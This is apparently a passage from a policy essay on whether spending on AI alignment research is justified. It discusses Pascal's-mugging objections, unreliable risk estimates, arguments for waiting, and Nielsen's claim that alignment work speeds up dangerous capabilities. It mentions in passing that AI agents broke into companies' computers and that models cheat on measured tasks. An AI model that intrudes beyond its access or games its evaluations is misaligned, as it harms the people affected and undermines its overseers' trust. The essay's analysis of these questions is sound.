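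But the chance that any one project prevents the catastrophe is much smaller than the risk. In the opening example, spending a billion dollars has a 1 in 33,000 chance of preventing it, and a single researcher's chance may be one in many millions. Each person's chance of preventing a disaster is also small in much ordinary safety work. One building inspector will probably never prevent a deadly fire, but a city with no inspectors will have more deadly fires. If the effects of a hundred projects like the one in the example could be added together, they would remove a tenth of the risk, whereas paying a hundred of Pascal's muggers wouldn't make anyone's reward noticeably more likely.

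Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can also show that spending isn't justified. Even in the version of Jones's model in which such high spending is optimal, the best amount falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% and his other assumptions stay the same. The comparison with the mugging is more accurate for arguments that count vast numbers of future people. If the future could hold 10^16 lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth 10,000 lives, and supporters of almost any speculative project could claim that it does that much. Leaving those lives out avoids this problem, and if the risk is a few percent, some spending can be justified without counting them.

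### Unreliable probabilities

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can use physics to calculate the path of an asteroid. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no tested theory, so forecasters are largely turning their intuitions into numbers. A good record of forecasting elections or wars doesn't help much. As long as AI hasn't caused extinction, estimates of 1% and 0.01% will both seem right.

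The adversarial collaboration supports them, since its participants studied the same material for weeks and still gave wildly different answers.

Shulman and Thornley reply that their estimates don't have to be accurate, because the risk often only has to exceed some low value to justify the work. If a life is worth $7 million and spending a billion dollars removes a thousandth of the risk, the work is worthwhile at any risk above about 0.002%. A government can therefore be very unsure whether the risk is 0.1% or 10% and still make the same decision.

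This is a good reply about the risk, but it takes for granted how much the work reduces that risk. If a billion dollars removes only a hundred-thousandth of the risk, the threshold rises to about 0.2%, which is higher than the sceptics' final median in the adversarial collaboration. Estimates of what alignment research achieves are at least as unreliable as estimates of the risk. Shulman and Thornley can partly avoid this difficulty for pandemics because Covid-19 showed how much damage one can do, whereas AI has no comparable record. Their pandemic measures would be worth the cost just for preventing other pandemics like Covid-19.

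Governments that refuse to use a probability still have to decide whether to fund alignment research. A government that spends nothing on it is acting as if the risk were low or the research useless. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be helpful even if the existential risk were negligible, and much alignment research meets that standard, because companies and their customers want AI agents that stay within their instructions whether or not a disobedient one could take over the world. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection counts for more against measures that would be worthwhile only if the risk were substantial, such as a worldwide ban on advanced AI.

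### Whether to wait

Hanson expected human-level AI to be at least a century away, so he thought it was too early for many people to work on alignment and that they could wait until the problems were concrete. Waiting lets researchers study the systems that cause the trouble instead of guessing what they will be like. Unspent money can also grow. At 5% a year after inflation, a dollar becomes about $130 in a century.

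By 2026, some of the problems had become concrete. AI agents had broken into real companies' computers, and researchers could measure how often a model cheated and test ways to stop it. Given this evidence, Hanson's advice supports working on these faults now. Because AI has improved so fast since he gave that advice, savings probably won't have a century to grow.

His advice still counts somewhat against work on systems that don't exist. Someone trying to align a superintelligence with an unknown design may be solving the wrong problem, and AI researchers a few years from now may solve the right one faster. But useful methods can take years to develop. Christiano began developing reinforcement learning from human feedback in the mid-2010s, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, which launched in 2022. If everyone had waited until chatbots became a practical problem, the method might not have been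 ready.

### Whether alignment work adds to the danger

That example can also count against alignment research. In *ASI existential risk* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks much of this work speeds up dangerous capabilities. Early chatbots were often offensive, and human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most quickly adopted consumer products in history. Its success helped start a race for more powerful AI. Nielsen expects this to keep happening, because each improvement in alignment makes AI more attractive to customers, governments and the media.

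Nielsen's deeper worry is about the power that AI gives to whoever uses it. There may be some cheap, easily made technology that could kill most of humanity, such as an engineered virus, and a superintelligent system could help people find it. One well-aligned system might refuse to help a doomsday cult, but armed forces, criminals and rival companies could build or adapt other systems. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to give much more help to someone trying to make a pandemic virus.

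Nielsen doesn't recommend building superintelligence without aligning it. He compares alignment to arm strength in swimming. A swimmer with weak arms should strengthen them, but one who trains only their arms will eventually get slower. He thinks people have confused the goal of making AI safe for humanity with keeping AI under control. He believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

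If he is right, some alignment work does more harm than good in expectation. Suppose the risk from misaligned AI is 3% and the risk from people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe is 8%, as Bentham's Bulldog estimated. Work that removes a thousandth of the misalignment risk lowers the total by 0.003 percentage points. That benefit is cancelled if the same work raises the misuse risk by about one part in 2,700, for example by bringing powerful systems forward before defences are ready.

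But Nielsen doesn't estimate how much alignment work speeds AI up, which is the difficult part. Companies would have had strong commercial reasons to make their chatbots polite even if nobody had worried about extinction, so safety researchers may have brought ChatGPT forward only a little. If those researchers had refused to help, companies might have released equally capable systems with worse faults. Nielsen is also less worried about losing control of AI than many alignment researchers are. Someone who thinks misalignment is the larger danger can accept that alignment work speeds AI up somewhat and still expect it to do more good than harm.

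His objection applies most strongly to research that mainly makes a company's products easier to sell, and much less to testing models for dangerous behaviour, investigating accidents or helping governments understand what the companies are doing. Nielsen suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society, especially its institutions and defences. A method that only makes an agent obedient enough to sell fails this test. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack passes it fairly well, since it gave the public an independent account of a failure inside OpenAI.
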